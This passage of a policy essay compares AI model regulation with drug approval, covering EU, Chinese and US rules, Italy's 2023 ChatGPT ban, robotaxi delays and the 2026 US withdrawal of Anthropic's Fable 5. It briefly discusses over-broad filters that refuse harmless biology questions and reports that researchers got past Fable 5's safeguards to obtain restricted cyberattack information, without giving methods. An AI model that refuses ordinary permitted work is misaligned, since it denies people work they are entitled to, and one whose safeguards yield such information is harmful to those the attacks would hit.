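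Lyons concludes from this uncertainty that a government certificate would give people a false sense of security. He points out that even developers with full access to their models can't stop the models from making things up. But approval doesn't have to promise perfection, since regulators approve drugs with serious side effects. And if nobody can measure a model's risks, the developer's assurance is no better than the government's.

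The uncertainty matters more for how long a regulator should wait. In Carpenter's earlier model, an agency delays a drug because it would learn something from more trials. If an agency would learn little from more tests of an AI model, it gains little by waiting, and it would do better to refuse the model outright or to allow its release to a few users and watch what happens. An official who fears blame may still ask for more tests, because a long record of testing helps defend a decision at a hearing.

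Even with a good test, the regulator has to know that the company ran it properly, which is hard even for drugs. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of the further research that companies had promised when the FDA approved their drugs in 2008. Five years later, the companies had completed only 26 of the 85 studies. For banks, American government agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022, but nothing comparable exists for AI.

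Developers abroad are another difficulty, because a harmful model can cross a border far more easily than a harmful drug. A country with strict rules might also lose laboratories to a laxer one. In drug regulation, however, European countries used to demand less evidence than the FDA, and over time they became stricter rather than causing American standards to fall.

Carpenter and Ezell see these as reasons to experiment with lighter rules first, such as reporting requirements, not as proof that approval regulation can never work. They also acknowledge that going slowly is risky, because the most severe harms might occur before the regulator has learned enough to prevent them.

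### Differences that affect blame

A regulator that could test models reliably might still be too cautious or too lenient, depending on who complained about its mistakes. AI companies, like drug companies, would fight restrictions, and that pressure favors leniency. A company whose best model was stuck in review would lose customers within weeks, and it could tell politicians, as Lyons does, that AI supports much of the country's economic growth. It could also go to court. The *Out of Control* article argues that compulsory approval of a technology that produces speech may violate the First Amendment, an argument that drug companies cannot make about their pills.

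AI companies that favor regulation want it mainly for large companies. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the Senate for an agency that would license AI development above a certain scale. Lyons accepts that Altman's concern about safety is sincere, but notes that established companies have often welcomed regulation that keeps competitors out. According to Huxiu, Hinton complains that the big companies endorse reasonable regulation in general but dislike the actual rules. Either way, officials would hear much more from OpenAI than from a startup that gave up.

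Competing models would make some wrongful restrictions easier to see. Wardell spent years comparing drug lists to show what Americans lacked, whereas anyone can try a rival's chatbot in an afternoon. If a regulator held back one model and a similar one went on sale abroad without causing trouble, the refusal would start to look foolish. That prospect gives regulators a reason to be lenient. But if the foreign model caused a disaster, the cautious officials would look wise, as Frances Kelsey did after thalidomide. No such comparison is possible for a model with no equal anywhere, which is the kind a frontier regulator would worry about most.

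Harm from AI is often hard to trace. The AI Now study identifies proof of causation as a major barrier to holding companies liable, and a victim of online fraud may never learn whether the criminal used AI, let alone which model. If the harm from releasing a model is as hard to trace as the benefits lost by restricting it, the regulator has no bias. If the harm is even harder to trace, the regulator will be too lenient.

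That reasoning applies to common, scattered harms such as fraud. After a major attack, however, investigators would search the suspects' computers and ask AI companies for their records, and a conversation with a particular model could become the most famous evidence in the case. Officials would therefore tend to be very careful about weapons, even while they were careless about fraud.

The benefits of AI are harder to count than those of drugs, which pushes regulators toward caution. Estimates of deaths from drug delay are rough, but they start from trials that measure how many lives a drug saves. No trial measures how many lives a general model would save, and capability tests measure only dangerous abilities. A regulator would have a detailed report on how a model might help a terrorist, but little information beyond the company's advertising about its benefits to other people. The AI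 Now Institute describes clear evidence of AI's specific benefits as something "we currently lack".

The two sides nearly agree that the benefits of AI systems should be assessed. AI Now wants developers to show what their systems are good for, partly because it suspects that some are good for very little. The *Out of Control* article says any safety evaluation should count the benefits lost through delay. If a regulator had to publish an estimate of those benefits, it would find a wrongful restriction harder to ignore, although a company could inflate the estimate.

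Governments also want to use AI models themselves, whereas an FDA reviewer has no professional need for the drugs he reviews. Defense and intelligence agencies would quickly tell the regulator if it held up a useful model. Their complaints help the public less if the agencies can get a model that ordinary users can't. The restriction then no longer hurts the best-connected people, so there is less pressure to lift it. Carpenter's drug regulator similarly became less hurried once patients had another treatment.

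A government can also impose requirements without a veto, by refusing to buy from companies that fail to meet them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists such a "procurement gate" among the most important requirements in OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework. Private customers could still buy the model, so a mistaken refusal would do less damage than a mistaken veto.

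Finally, an AI regulator has many options between approving a model and blocking it. It could require filters on certain subjects, limit access to verified users, or use export controls to keep a model from foreigners. Drug regulators have some intermediate options too, such as prescriptions and warning labels, but they can't require a pill to work only for approved patients. Lyons praises an example from a private company, Anthropic, which announced in April 2026 that it would not yet release its Mythos model to the public, because the model was too good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic gave access to a small group of companies, including Amazon and Google, so that they could strengthen their defenses first.

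A mistaken partial restriction does less harm than mistakenly refusing a model outright, but officials may impose more partial restrictions. Refusing a model outright would start a public fight with its developer. A filter on biology questions, or a rule that admits only large organizations, would satisfy most paying customers and leave out people who are poorly placed to object, such as a researcher at a small university or a programmer in a poor country. The invisible graveyard argument seems to fit AI best here, and it implies many small mistaken restrictions rather than a few big ones.

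### Who can stop a release

The European Union has the clearest legal power to remove a general-purpose model from the market. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can also demand documents, get access to a model for testing and require the company to reduce a risk. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026.

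This is still far from drug approval, because a company does not need the office's permission to release a model. The European Commission says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" with companies and use its formal powers when those fail. A company can also end a formal case by promising to deal with the risk. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Commission can make such a promise legally binding and take no further action, much as it does in competition cases.

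The EU's AI Act most resembles drug approval in its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring. These rules require an assessment before sale, though the company often does its own. Amendments have postponed them until December 2027, or until August 2028 for AI built into products that other laws already regulate, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

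China comes closer to a true veto. Since August 2023, a company has generally had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. Much of the assessment concerns political content. A 2024 technical standard calls for the model to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of acceptable ones. The second requirement limits wrongful restriction, which rules in any country rarely do, although it covers refused answers and not delays in releasing models.

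American states have chosen disclosure instead. The table draws on *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article by the news site The Paypers, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a July article by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

| Law | Main requirements for large developers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
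| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | Registration open; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Undergo an independent audit every year | Takes effect at the start of 2027; audits begin in 2028 |

None of the three creates an approval process. New York came closest. The bill its legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed that ban. The penalties are also small by European standards. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $300 million under the EU's rules, but at most $1 million for a first violation in New York.

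These laws change what officials can be blamed for. Officials in Brussels and Albany don't certify models as safe, so none of them has to sign an approval like the one Miller's supervisor refused to sign. In Europe, a model stays on sale if officials do nothing. To restrict it, an official must act visibly against a powerful company, which can challenge the order in court. Omission bias and fear of complaints therefore both favor leniency. The disclosure laws could gradually weaken this effect, because an incident report filed before a disaster would be evidence that officials knew of the danger and did nothing.

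By late 2026, Congress had not given any federal agency a general power to license AI models, but the White House had become involved in decisions about individual releases under an executive order. In July, the Cato Institute (2026) argued that the order might have created an "FDA for AI" in practice. It objected that outsiders did not know what had made certain models too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough. The FDA at least tells companies what evidence it wants. When the standard is secret, outsiders cannot identify a wrongful restriction or approval, and officials can avoid blame for either until something goes visibly wrong.

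## What happened where AI products were banned or delayed

Nobody can observe how a withheld AI product would have affected the people who went without it, but researchers can sometimes estimate this by comparing a place that lost the product with similar places that kept it. Italy's four-week ban on ChatGPT in 2023 allowed the best such comparison. Late product launches in the European Union and the slow arrival of self-driving cars allow only rougher ones.

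### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On March 20, 2023, a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' chat histories and personal details to other users. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI cut off Italian users on March 31. Garante privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023) lists the conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, let people object to that use, name a valid legal basis for training on the data, and ask users their age. OpenAI restored service in Italy on April 28.

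Italy's ban on ChatGPT came without warning, affected one country and had nothing to do with how useful ChatGPT was. If Italians' work changed in April and their neighbors' work did not, the ban was probably the reason. For example, if Italian programmers' output fell by 8% while French programmers' output fell by 2%, economists would attribute the 6-point difference to the ban.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared about 1,800 users in Italy with 6,400 in Austria and France on GitHub, a website that records programmers' work on public software projects. It reported that the Italian users' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days of Italy's ChatGPT ban and then recovered.

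The 50% figure is much weaker than it sounds. It covers only releases, meaning finished versions of a program that other people can download, by users who listed an employer or other organization. Three broader measures of activity showed no clear change. Releases are also rare: about 2.4% of these users made one on a given day, and the ban cut this by 1.2 percentage points. Italy had fewer than 1,000 such users, so the drop amounts to roughly two dozen fewer releases.

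A year later the same economists replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which reached a different conclusion. They studied more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and looked at four working days before the ban and four after. Overall output did not change significantly, although Italians closed about a third fewer "issues" (reported bugs and requests). Less experienced users did better without ChatGPT. They were about 8% more likely to produce something on a given day, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. The economists suggest that these users had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes. But the acceptance measure rose by almost half, which is hard to attribute to four days without a chatbot.

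*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) found nearly the opposite over a longer period. The study followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. During the ban, Italians' productivity, measured by new projects, code updates and proposed changes, was 6.4% lower than would be expected from the comparison with France and Portugal. It fell by 15.2% among the newest quarter of users and did not change significantly among the rest.

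The 6.4% drop depends somewhat on which weeks before the ban it is measured against. The week-by-week estimates show Italians doing relatively well in the first month of the study, before the ban was in prospect. The drop is about 4% when measured against only the last four weeks before the ban. Bonabi and colleagues also credit ChatGPT with a 9.6% rise in reviewing and discussing other people's code. This figure compares the weeks after the ban with the weeks before it, and Italians had ChatGPT in both periods, so it is weak evidence of harm from the ban.

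The longer period does not fully explain the disagreement about beginners, because output in the 2025 study was already down by about 8% in the first week. The two teams also measured different things. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly measured whether a person did anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted how much each person did. It remains unclear whether beginners gained or lost.

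### Workarounds and substitutes

Many Italians probably kept using ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky estimate that Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale on the ban's first working day. Use of a hard-to-block version of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, rose by about 9% over the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky originally thought that programmers had produced less because they were busy getting around the ban.

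Bonabi and colleagues tried to rule out VPN use by looking only at the first week, assuming that few people would have had a VPN so soon, but the search data suggest that people went looking for VPNs that week.

The teams also disagree about substitutes. Kreitmeir and Raschky state that Italians could still use the rival chatbots Bard and Claude, but Google did not launch Bard in the EU until July 2023, and Anthropic did not launch Claude there until May 2024. Programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a paid code-completion tool. Bonabi and colleagues found similar losses in programming languages with and without Copilot support, which suggests that few people switched to it.

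Because of the workarounds, these studies understate how much ChatGPT helped programmers. They are less misleading about the harm from the ban, since a ban does less harm when people can quickly get around it.

### Share prices during the ban

*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) covers a wider range of businesses. It matches 228 Italian companies with 228 from elsewhere in the EU and Britain in the same industries and with similar size and profits. ChatGPT could help with an especially large share of the work in information companies and in professional and technical services. During the ban, shares in Italian companies of these types did 8.7% worse than the comparison predicted. Small and young companies also did worse than large and old ones.

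More than half of the 8.7% gap came from gains in the other countries, where the exposed companies beat the rest by 4.7%. In Italy, they trailed by about 4%. The ban may have kept Italian companies from sharing in the gains, but something else could have lifted technology shares abroad.

The timing of the losses is also odd, because investors usually react to surprising news at once. In a simpler comparison within Italy, exposed companies lost 1.5% against others in the three days after the announcement and 5.5% by the end of the ban. Their shares did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT came back, though losing a tool for four weeks should not permanently reduce a company's value by several percent. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that the ban made investors worry about future regulation. That is plausible, but it would mean the price drop measures fear of the Garante more than the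 value of ChatGPT.

The Italian stock market as a whole did not move significantly. One proposed explanation is that the ban protected large companies from smaller competitors, which would make part of the loss a transfer from one group of shareholders to another.

Their evidence on financial analysts is more convincing, because it compares analysts covering the same company. Analysts based in Italy became about 11 percentage points less likely than foreign analysts to issue a forecast about a given Italian company in a month. The accounting-journal version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), concentrates on this result and does not mention the 8.7% in its abstract. It also reports that the analysts' reports showed fewer signs of AI writing during the ban and that their forecasts became less accurate.

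Together, the studies show a modest loss for some kinds of work. They can't show how large the loss from a ban would be now, because the ChatGPT of April 2023 could write short pieces of code but could not do a day's work by itself, as the best models of 2026 often can. They also don't measure what Italians gained. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the ban with a privacy notice, age checks, and a way for people to keep their data out of training, all within weeks. If those changes would not have happened otherwise, and if people value them, they may have been worth a month of slightly lower output.

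### Late launches in the European Union

Several companies have launched AI products in the EU months after launching them elsewhere.

| Product | First launch | EU launch | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023, US and Britain | July 2023 | Almost 4 months |
| Anthropic's Claude chatbot | July 2023, US and Britain | May 2024 | 10 months |
| Meta's AI assistant | September 2023, US test version | March 2025 | About 18 months |
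| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024, US | March 2025 | 5 months |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024, US | February 2025 | Under 3 months |
| Apple's Siri AI on iPhones and iPads | Planned for late 2026 | No date as of June 2026 | Unknown |

None of these products needed a license, so the delays are harder to blame on regulators than the drug lag was. Data protection law still contributed to them. In June 2023 Ireland's data protection authority, which supervises Google for the whole EU, said the company had not given it enough information about Bard, and Google held the product back for another month. But Britain had kept nearly the same law after leaving the EU, and both Bard and Claude were available there from the start. The text of the law therefore can't fully explain the delays, which must also have depended on how strictly companies expected officials to apply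 it and how much they wanted the market.

Meta's delay in launching its AI assistant in Europe was partly a legal problem and partly a commercial choice. In June 2024 the Irish authority got Meta to pause its plan to train AI on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta said it could offer only a second-rate assistant without the posts, and it put off the European launch. It then launched the assistant in March 2025, two months before it resumed the training, so it could have launched earlier without the data but chose not to. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, the pause also improved the training plan, which gave people a better way to object and removed identifying details from the data.

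Apple and the EU have argued publicly about who is responsible for the delay of Apple's AI features in Europe. The Digital Markets Act requires the largest technology companies to give rivals the same access to their devices that they give themselves. In June 2026 Apple said this law would keep its new Siri AI off iPhones and iPads in the EU. Stan (2026) points out in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* that Apple gave no timeline this time.

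*Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (Chan, 2026) reports Apple's claims that the European Commission's reading of the law would force the company to open users' data to any AI assistant without proper protection, and that the Commission had rejected its plan to phase in access over 18 months. A Commission spokesman replied that Apple had simply asked for an 18-month exemption and that the decision to hold Siri back was "Apple's and Apple's only".

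Both explanations could be partly right. Opening a phone to outside assistants does carry privacy risks, and Apple would break the law if it launched the feature without opening the phone to them. But Apple also profits from keeping rivals out, and customers who blame Brussels for a missing feature may help Apple get the law changed. Outsiders can't distinguish these motives by looking only at the delay. If the Commission accepted a privacy safeguard that still let rivals in, how quickly Apple then launched would be better evidence.

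The evidence for an AI counterpart to the drug lag is thin. Wardell's counts included drugs that reached America first, whereas the table lists only products that were late. OpenAI released GPT-4 and GPT-5 in most of Europe on the same day as in the United States. The known delays were also much shorter than the drug lag, and Europeans could use competing products in the meantime. Those who couldn't use Bard in the spring of 2023 could use ChatGPT instead, so they probably lost little, except in Italy, where ChatGPT was also unavailable for most of April.

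No one seems to have estimated how much Europeans lost because of these delays. The Italian method would not work well here, because people who have never had a product do not suddenly change how they work.

### Self-driving cars and the cost of waiting

Self-driving cars fit the drug critics' argument more closely, because the benefit of an earlier launch would be fewer deaths. In 2016 Mark Rosekind, then head of the US road safety regulator, made the same argument. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* quotes him as saying that 35,200 people had died on American roads the year before, and asking how many more might die "if we wait". The theory of blame would not lead us to expect a regulator to draw attention to deaths caused by delay.

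Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, researchers at the policy institute RAND, tried to answer him in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). Their model adds up deaths in each year from two sources:

deaths = miles driven by people × their death rate + miles driven by automated cars × their death rate

Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* describes a study that compared allowing autonomous vehicles once they were 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. The researchers ran 500 scenarios, which differed in how quickly people adopted the cars and how quickly the cars improved. Allowing the cars earlier saved more lives over 15 years in nearly all of the scenarios, and over 30 years in all of them. The savings could reach thousands of lives over 15 years and hundreds of thousands over 30.

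Very little of this comes from the cars being 10% safer. If such cars took over a tenth of all driving, they would prevent about 350 of 35,000 deaths a year. If they were 90% safer, they would prevent 3,150. The large totals come from the assumption that cars improve faster once many of them are on the road, so an early launch brings the 90% safer cars sooner. If companies could learn as much from a small test fleet, waiting would lead to far fewer additional deaths.

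Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, has since supplied some evidence on this. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, in a 2025 article in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, compared 56.7 million miles of driverless Waymo travel with human driving in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, with a margin of error from 39% to 99%, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. By September 2025 the company had reached 127 million miles and reported 91% fewer serious-injury crashes.

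Kusano and most of his colleagues worked for Waymo, but an insurer reached a similar result. Swiss Re worked with the company to compare Waymo's insurance claims over 25.3 million miles with those of human drivers, and found 92% fewer injury claims. Neither comparison covers enough miles to show whether the cars save lives. Americans have roughly one fatal crash for every 80 to 90 million miles, so even 127 million miles would normally include only one or two.

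Still, if the injury figures are about right, Waymo built a car much safer than a human driver while driving less than 0.01% of the miles Americans drive in a year. That is evidence against the assumption that the cars had to be widely used before they could become safe, but it doesn't weaken the case for spreading them quickly now. If 90% safer cars did a tenth of American driving, each year of delay would mean about 3,000 more deaths. Regulators would be responsible for only some of those deaths, because robotaxis also spread slowly in states with few restrictions, such as Arizona and Texas.

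### The Cruise crash

On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023. Cruise then stopped driverless service nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars, and its chief executive resigned. General Motors gave up on robotaxis in December 2024.

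About 41,000 people died on American roads in 2023, or 112 a day. Hardly any of those deaths made national news, and nobody can identify which of them happened because robotaxis were not yet common. Years earlier, The Drive's *Waiting for Perfect Self-Driving Cars Will Cost Lives, Researchers Argue* had described how a self-driving car's "slightest fender bender" attracted more attention than ordinary fatal crashes.

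But the suspension is a poor example of officials panicking over one visible victim. The department also accused Cruise of withholding the part of the video that showed the dragging, and Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report. A regulator that relies on companies' own crash reports has good reason to punish withholding and false reporting severely, however safe the cars are. California also let Waymo keep operating and approved its expansion to Los Angeles five months later, though stopping both companies would have been safer for officials who only wanted to avoid blame.

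Suspending Cruise did little direct harm. The company had driven about five million miles in its history without a human at the wheel, and human drivers would be expected to cause well under one death over that distance. Any larger harm came from losing a competitor that might have pushed Waymo to expand faster.

### Who counted the losses and who paid for them

University economists measured what Italian programmers and analysts lost. RAND modeled the deaths from waiting for safer automated cars, and Waymo and an insurer measured the injuries that Waymo's cars avoided. The regulators in these cases mostly collected evidence about harm. Since 2021, for example, the US road safety regulator has required companies to report crashes involving automated cars, but no rule could make anyone report crashes the cars prevented.

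Officials faced some criticism for restricting AI. Days after Italy banned ChatGPT, Deputy Prime Minister Matteo Salvini said that young people and companies were using it for work and that Italy would fall behind the rest of Europe. *A cautionary tale* (Savat, 2023) quotes Bertomeu's complaint that the Garante had acted without consulting the people affected or elected officials. The ban lasted only four weeks, perhaps partly because ChatGPT's users knew what they had lost.

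The criticism does not seem to have made the Garante more timid. It fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 and banned the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in 2025, a ban still in force in March 2026. That month Rome's civil court annulled the fine on jurisdictional grounds unrelated to the costs of the ChatGPT ban (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The judge held that the Garante should have passed the case to the Irish authority, because OpenAI had acquired a recognized European base in Dublin while the case was open.

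## The US government's decisions on frontier models in 2026

In June 2026 the US government for the first time made an AI company withdraw a model that the public was already using. Two weeks later it asked a second company to hold back a new model. These cases are the closest test so far of whether the argument made by critics of drug regulation also applies to officials who restrict AI, though a long quarrel between the government and the first company makes them hard to interpret.

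### From alarm in April to a voluntary program in June

For months, officials in the Trump administration had mostly dismissed the idea that AI threatened national security. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the change in their view to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos but did not release it to the public.

Some officials were more worried about excessive caution. Dean Ball, who had served briefly in the administration, recalls in his June Hyperdimensional essay *Leviathan Waking* that the former White House AI czar David Sacks suggested Anthropic had a habit of crying wolf. A few weeks later, Sacks argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Mythos and praised OpenAI for releasing it widely. He wrote that it "may be the first cyber model that defenders actually get to use", in effect complaining that a wrongful restriction had hurt defenders.

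Others wanted models to pass a test first. Kevin Hassett made his comparison with FDA approval on May 6, while describing an executive order the White House was considering. According to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026), he wanted the order to give everybody "a clear roadmap".

The order that President Trump signed on June 2 was much weaker than Hassett's comparison suggested. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), as the order is titled in the Federal Register, makes the director of the National Security Agency responsible for deciding which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to attack computer networks. Developers may then choose to let the government inspect such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. Under section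 3(c), none of this authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

The order created a process for designating models as dangerous, but the designation carried no compulsory restriction. It did not require anyone to estimate what the public would lose while officials examined a model, although it told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities use such models for defense. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order did not define a covered frontier model and the program would have gaps if major developers declined to take part.

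### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with strict filters, to the general public. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic asked Congress the next day to require independent testing of the most powerful models and to let the government block or delay dangerous ones. On June 12 the government blocked Anthropic's own models.

The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It used export control law to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, notes that the ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not tell which of its customers were Americans, so it turned both models off for everyone and left its older models running.

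The government said it was protecting national security. Officials feared that hostile users could get around the models' safeguards, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The market research firm IDC (2026) reports that the decision followed a warning from Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, whose researchers had obtained restricted information about cyberattacks. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had little to gain from a false alarm.

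The government's case for acting was stronger than its paperwork suggested. Fable 5 was Mythos with added filters, and two months earlier Anthropic had considered Mythos too dangerous for general release. If the filters could fail, the public might have access to the model Anthropic had wanted to withhold. Officials had no quick way to find out how much of Mythos's ability a determined attacker could reach.

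In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic said that the government's letter contained no details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. The company said it had reviewed a demonstration and found that the weakness was narrow and had exposed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models, including GPT-5.5, could also find. It added that before the release, the company, government testers and outside groups had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a method that defeated them in general. Anthropic argued that no developer could promise perfect resistance, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases.

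Anthropic had a lot of money at stake. Investors had valued it at $965 billion, and it had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. But some security researchers agreed with the company. AI Village, which has held public events to break AI safeguards, including one in which the Defense Department took part, helped write an open letter of protest on June 14. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* accepts that determined attackers can get past safeguards but calls this a limitation of all such models. It adds that many volunteers who maintain free software, often foreigners, were using AI to fix flaws before criminals could exploit them.

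The group took its description of the weakness from Anthropic, so its statement is not independent evidence that the weakness was minor. The group's argument about defenders holds even if the weakness was serious.

The main technical disagreement was about how much Fable 5 added to what attackers already had. If GPT-5.5 was just as useful to them, withdrawing Fable 5 protected hardly anyone. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (2026) argues that the problem is the general rise in AI's abilities, which action against one model cannot stop. Restricting one model can still give people time to repair software, which was Anthropic's reason for giving Mythos to selected companies first. But the June order also took the models away from the people doing the repairs.

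### Claims of a political motive

Some observers thought the government was punishing Anthropic. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its models because the company would not let the Pentagon use them for every lawful purpose. It wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the company won a preliminary court victory against that label on March 26, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker.

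Others blamed Anthropic for advertising its models as dangerous. Kahn quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who wrote that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word".

Ball explained the episode with a parable. In a country without an FDA, where officials boast that they don't license drugs, a company announces a drug that cures a major cancer but kills at a slightly higher dose. It limits the drug to approved patients and monitors them. The alarmed government offers drug companies a voluntary safety review, but the company has done its own study, so it skips the review and releases the drug. A few patients are hospitalized, but none die. The company says this is normal for a new drug and that millions will benefit. The officials can think only of the patients in the hospital, and they ban the drug indefinitely, taking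 the country from too little regulation to far too much within weeks.

This is close to the drug critics' argument that a few visible patients outweigh millions of others. But the real officials had even less evidence than the officials in Ball's parable. Anthropic said nobody had told it of a safeguard bypass that led to harm, so the government was reacting to possible future victims. Ball also puts much of the blame on broken trust. It is unclear whether the officials in his parable want a safer drug or an apology, and wanting an apology is a different motive from fearing a scandal.

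The government later restricted OpenAI too, although it had no such quarrel with that company, which is some evidence against a purely personal motive. But it sent OpenAI a request before its launch, whereas it gave Anthropic an order after its model had launched. Bove mentions a possible reason for the difference, which is that Anthropic had refused a request to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, according to Politico.

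### How access returned

In late June the government let Anthropic give Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had been working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic promised to show the government future models before release and to work with Amazon, Google and Microsoft on a common scale for rating weaknesses in safeguards.

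Ordinary users got back a more limited product, although Bove describes the result as a return to the earlier situation. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, a Cato Institute article, Londoño (2026) reports that Fable 5 returned with new safeguards that switched users to weaker models more often. Many users had already found the original filters too broad. Ball notes, for example, that people who asked about biology often got an answer from Anthropic's previous model. After June 30, more people with harmless questions presumably got worse answers, and some may not have known why.

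On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, whose names it had given to the government. Sam Altman called the limited release "bad news" and said publicly that the government had requested it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, quotes an Axios report of July 8 that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The request had delayed that launch by about 12 days.

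The voluntary program was due by August 1. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported two days later that the White House would not say what was in it or who had seen it. On August 4, officials discussed the program with more than ten AI companies. Officials shared the details only with the companies present, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Five Democratic senators had already asked what standards the government was using and what had justified the controls on Anthropic.

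Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the program leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. This exemption is odd if officials were mainly trying to avoid blame for a disaster, because nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have copied it. Officials may have thought open models were not yet capable enough to matter. They may also have listened to Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, which oppose early restrictions on such models.

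In September, a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the program. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that only big companies had read it. The program, Hassett's clear roadmap, was still secret on October 13, so most of the people who might need it could not read it. That day, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote that the public did not know, among other things, which models it covered.

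### Who noticed the loss and who got the blame

Fable 5's users knew at once that the restriction had harmed them, whereas critics of the FDA say that people harmed by a restriction rarely know it. The users had been working with the model that week, and Anthropic told them on the evening of June 12 who had taken it away. Researchers were protesting by that Sunday.

The complaints came mostly from Anthropic, security experts and policy writers, all of them used to being heard in Washington. Nobody seems to have measured what ordinary users lost. The method economists used to study Italy's ban on ChatGPT would not work here, because Fable 5 became unavailable everywhere at once, leaving no unaffected country for comparison. The loss was smaller than the model's full value, since people could still use GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's older models.

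Most critics blamed the government, though no individual official seems to have suffered for the decision. Ball could not find out which officials had learned of the weakness and demanded the withdrawal. By August, Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, shared the lead on AI oversight. When responsibility is this unclear, "the Trump administration" can be heavily criticized without damage to any official's career.

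If an attack had occurred after the head of Amazon warned the government, investigators would probably have asked who heard the warning and why that person did nothing. Fear of that question could explain why officials acted within days of the release and on so little evidence. Genuine alarm could also explain it, and people outside the government can't tell the two motives apart.

A recall only three days after the release does fit the drug critics' theory better than it fits a simple bias toward inaction.

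The reversal was also quick. As with AIDS drugs in the 1980s, officials moved faster when the people waiting knew what they were missing. But the government lifted the restriction everybody could see, while Anthropic kept stricter filters, which cause small losses that are hard to notice. This outcome fits the critics' argument better than the withdrawal does.

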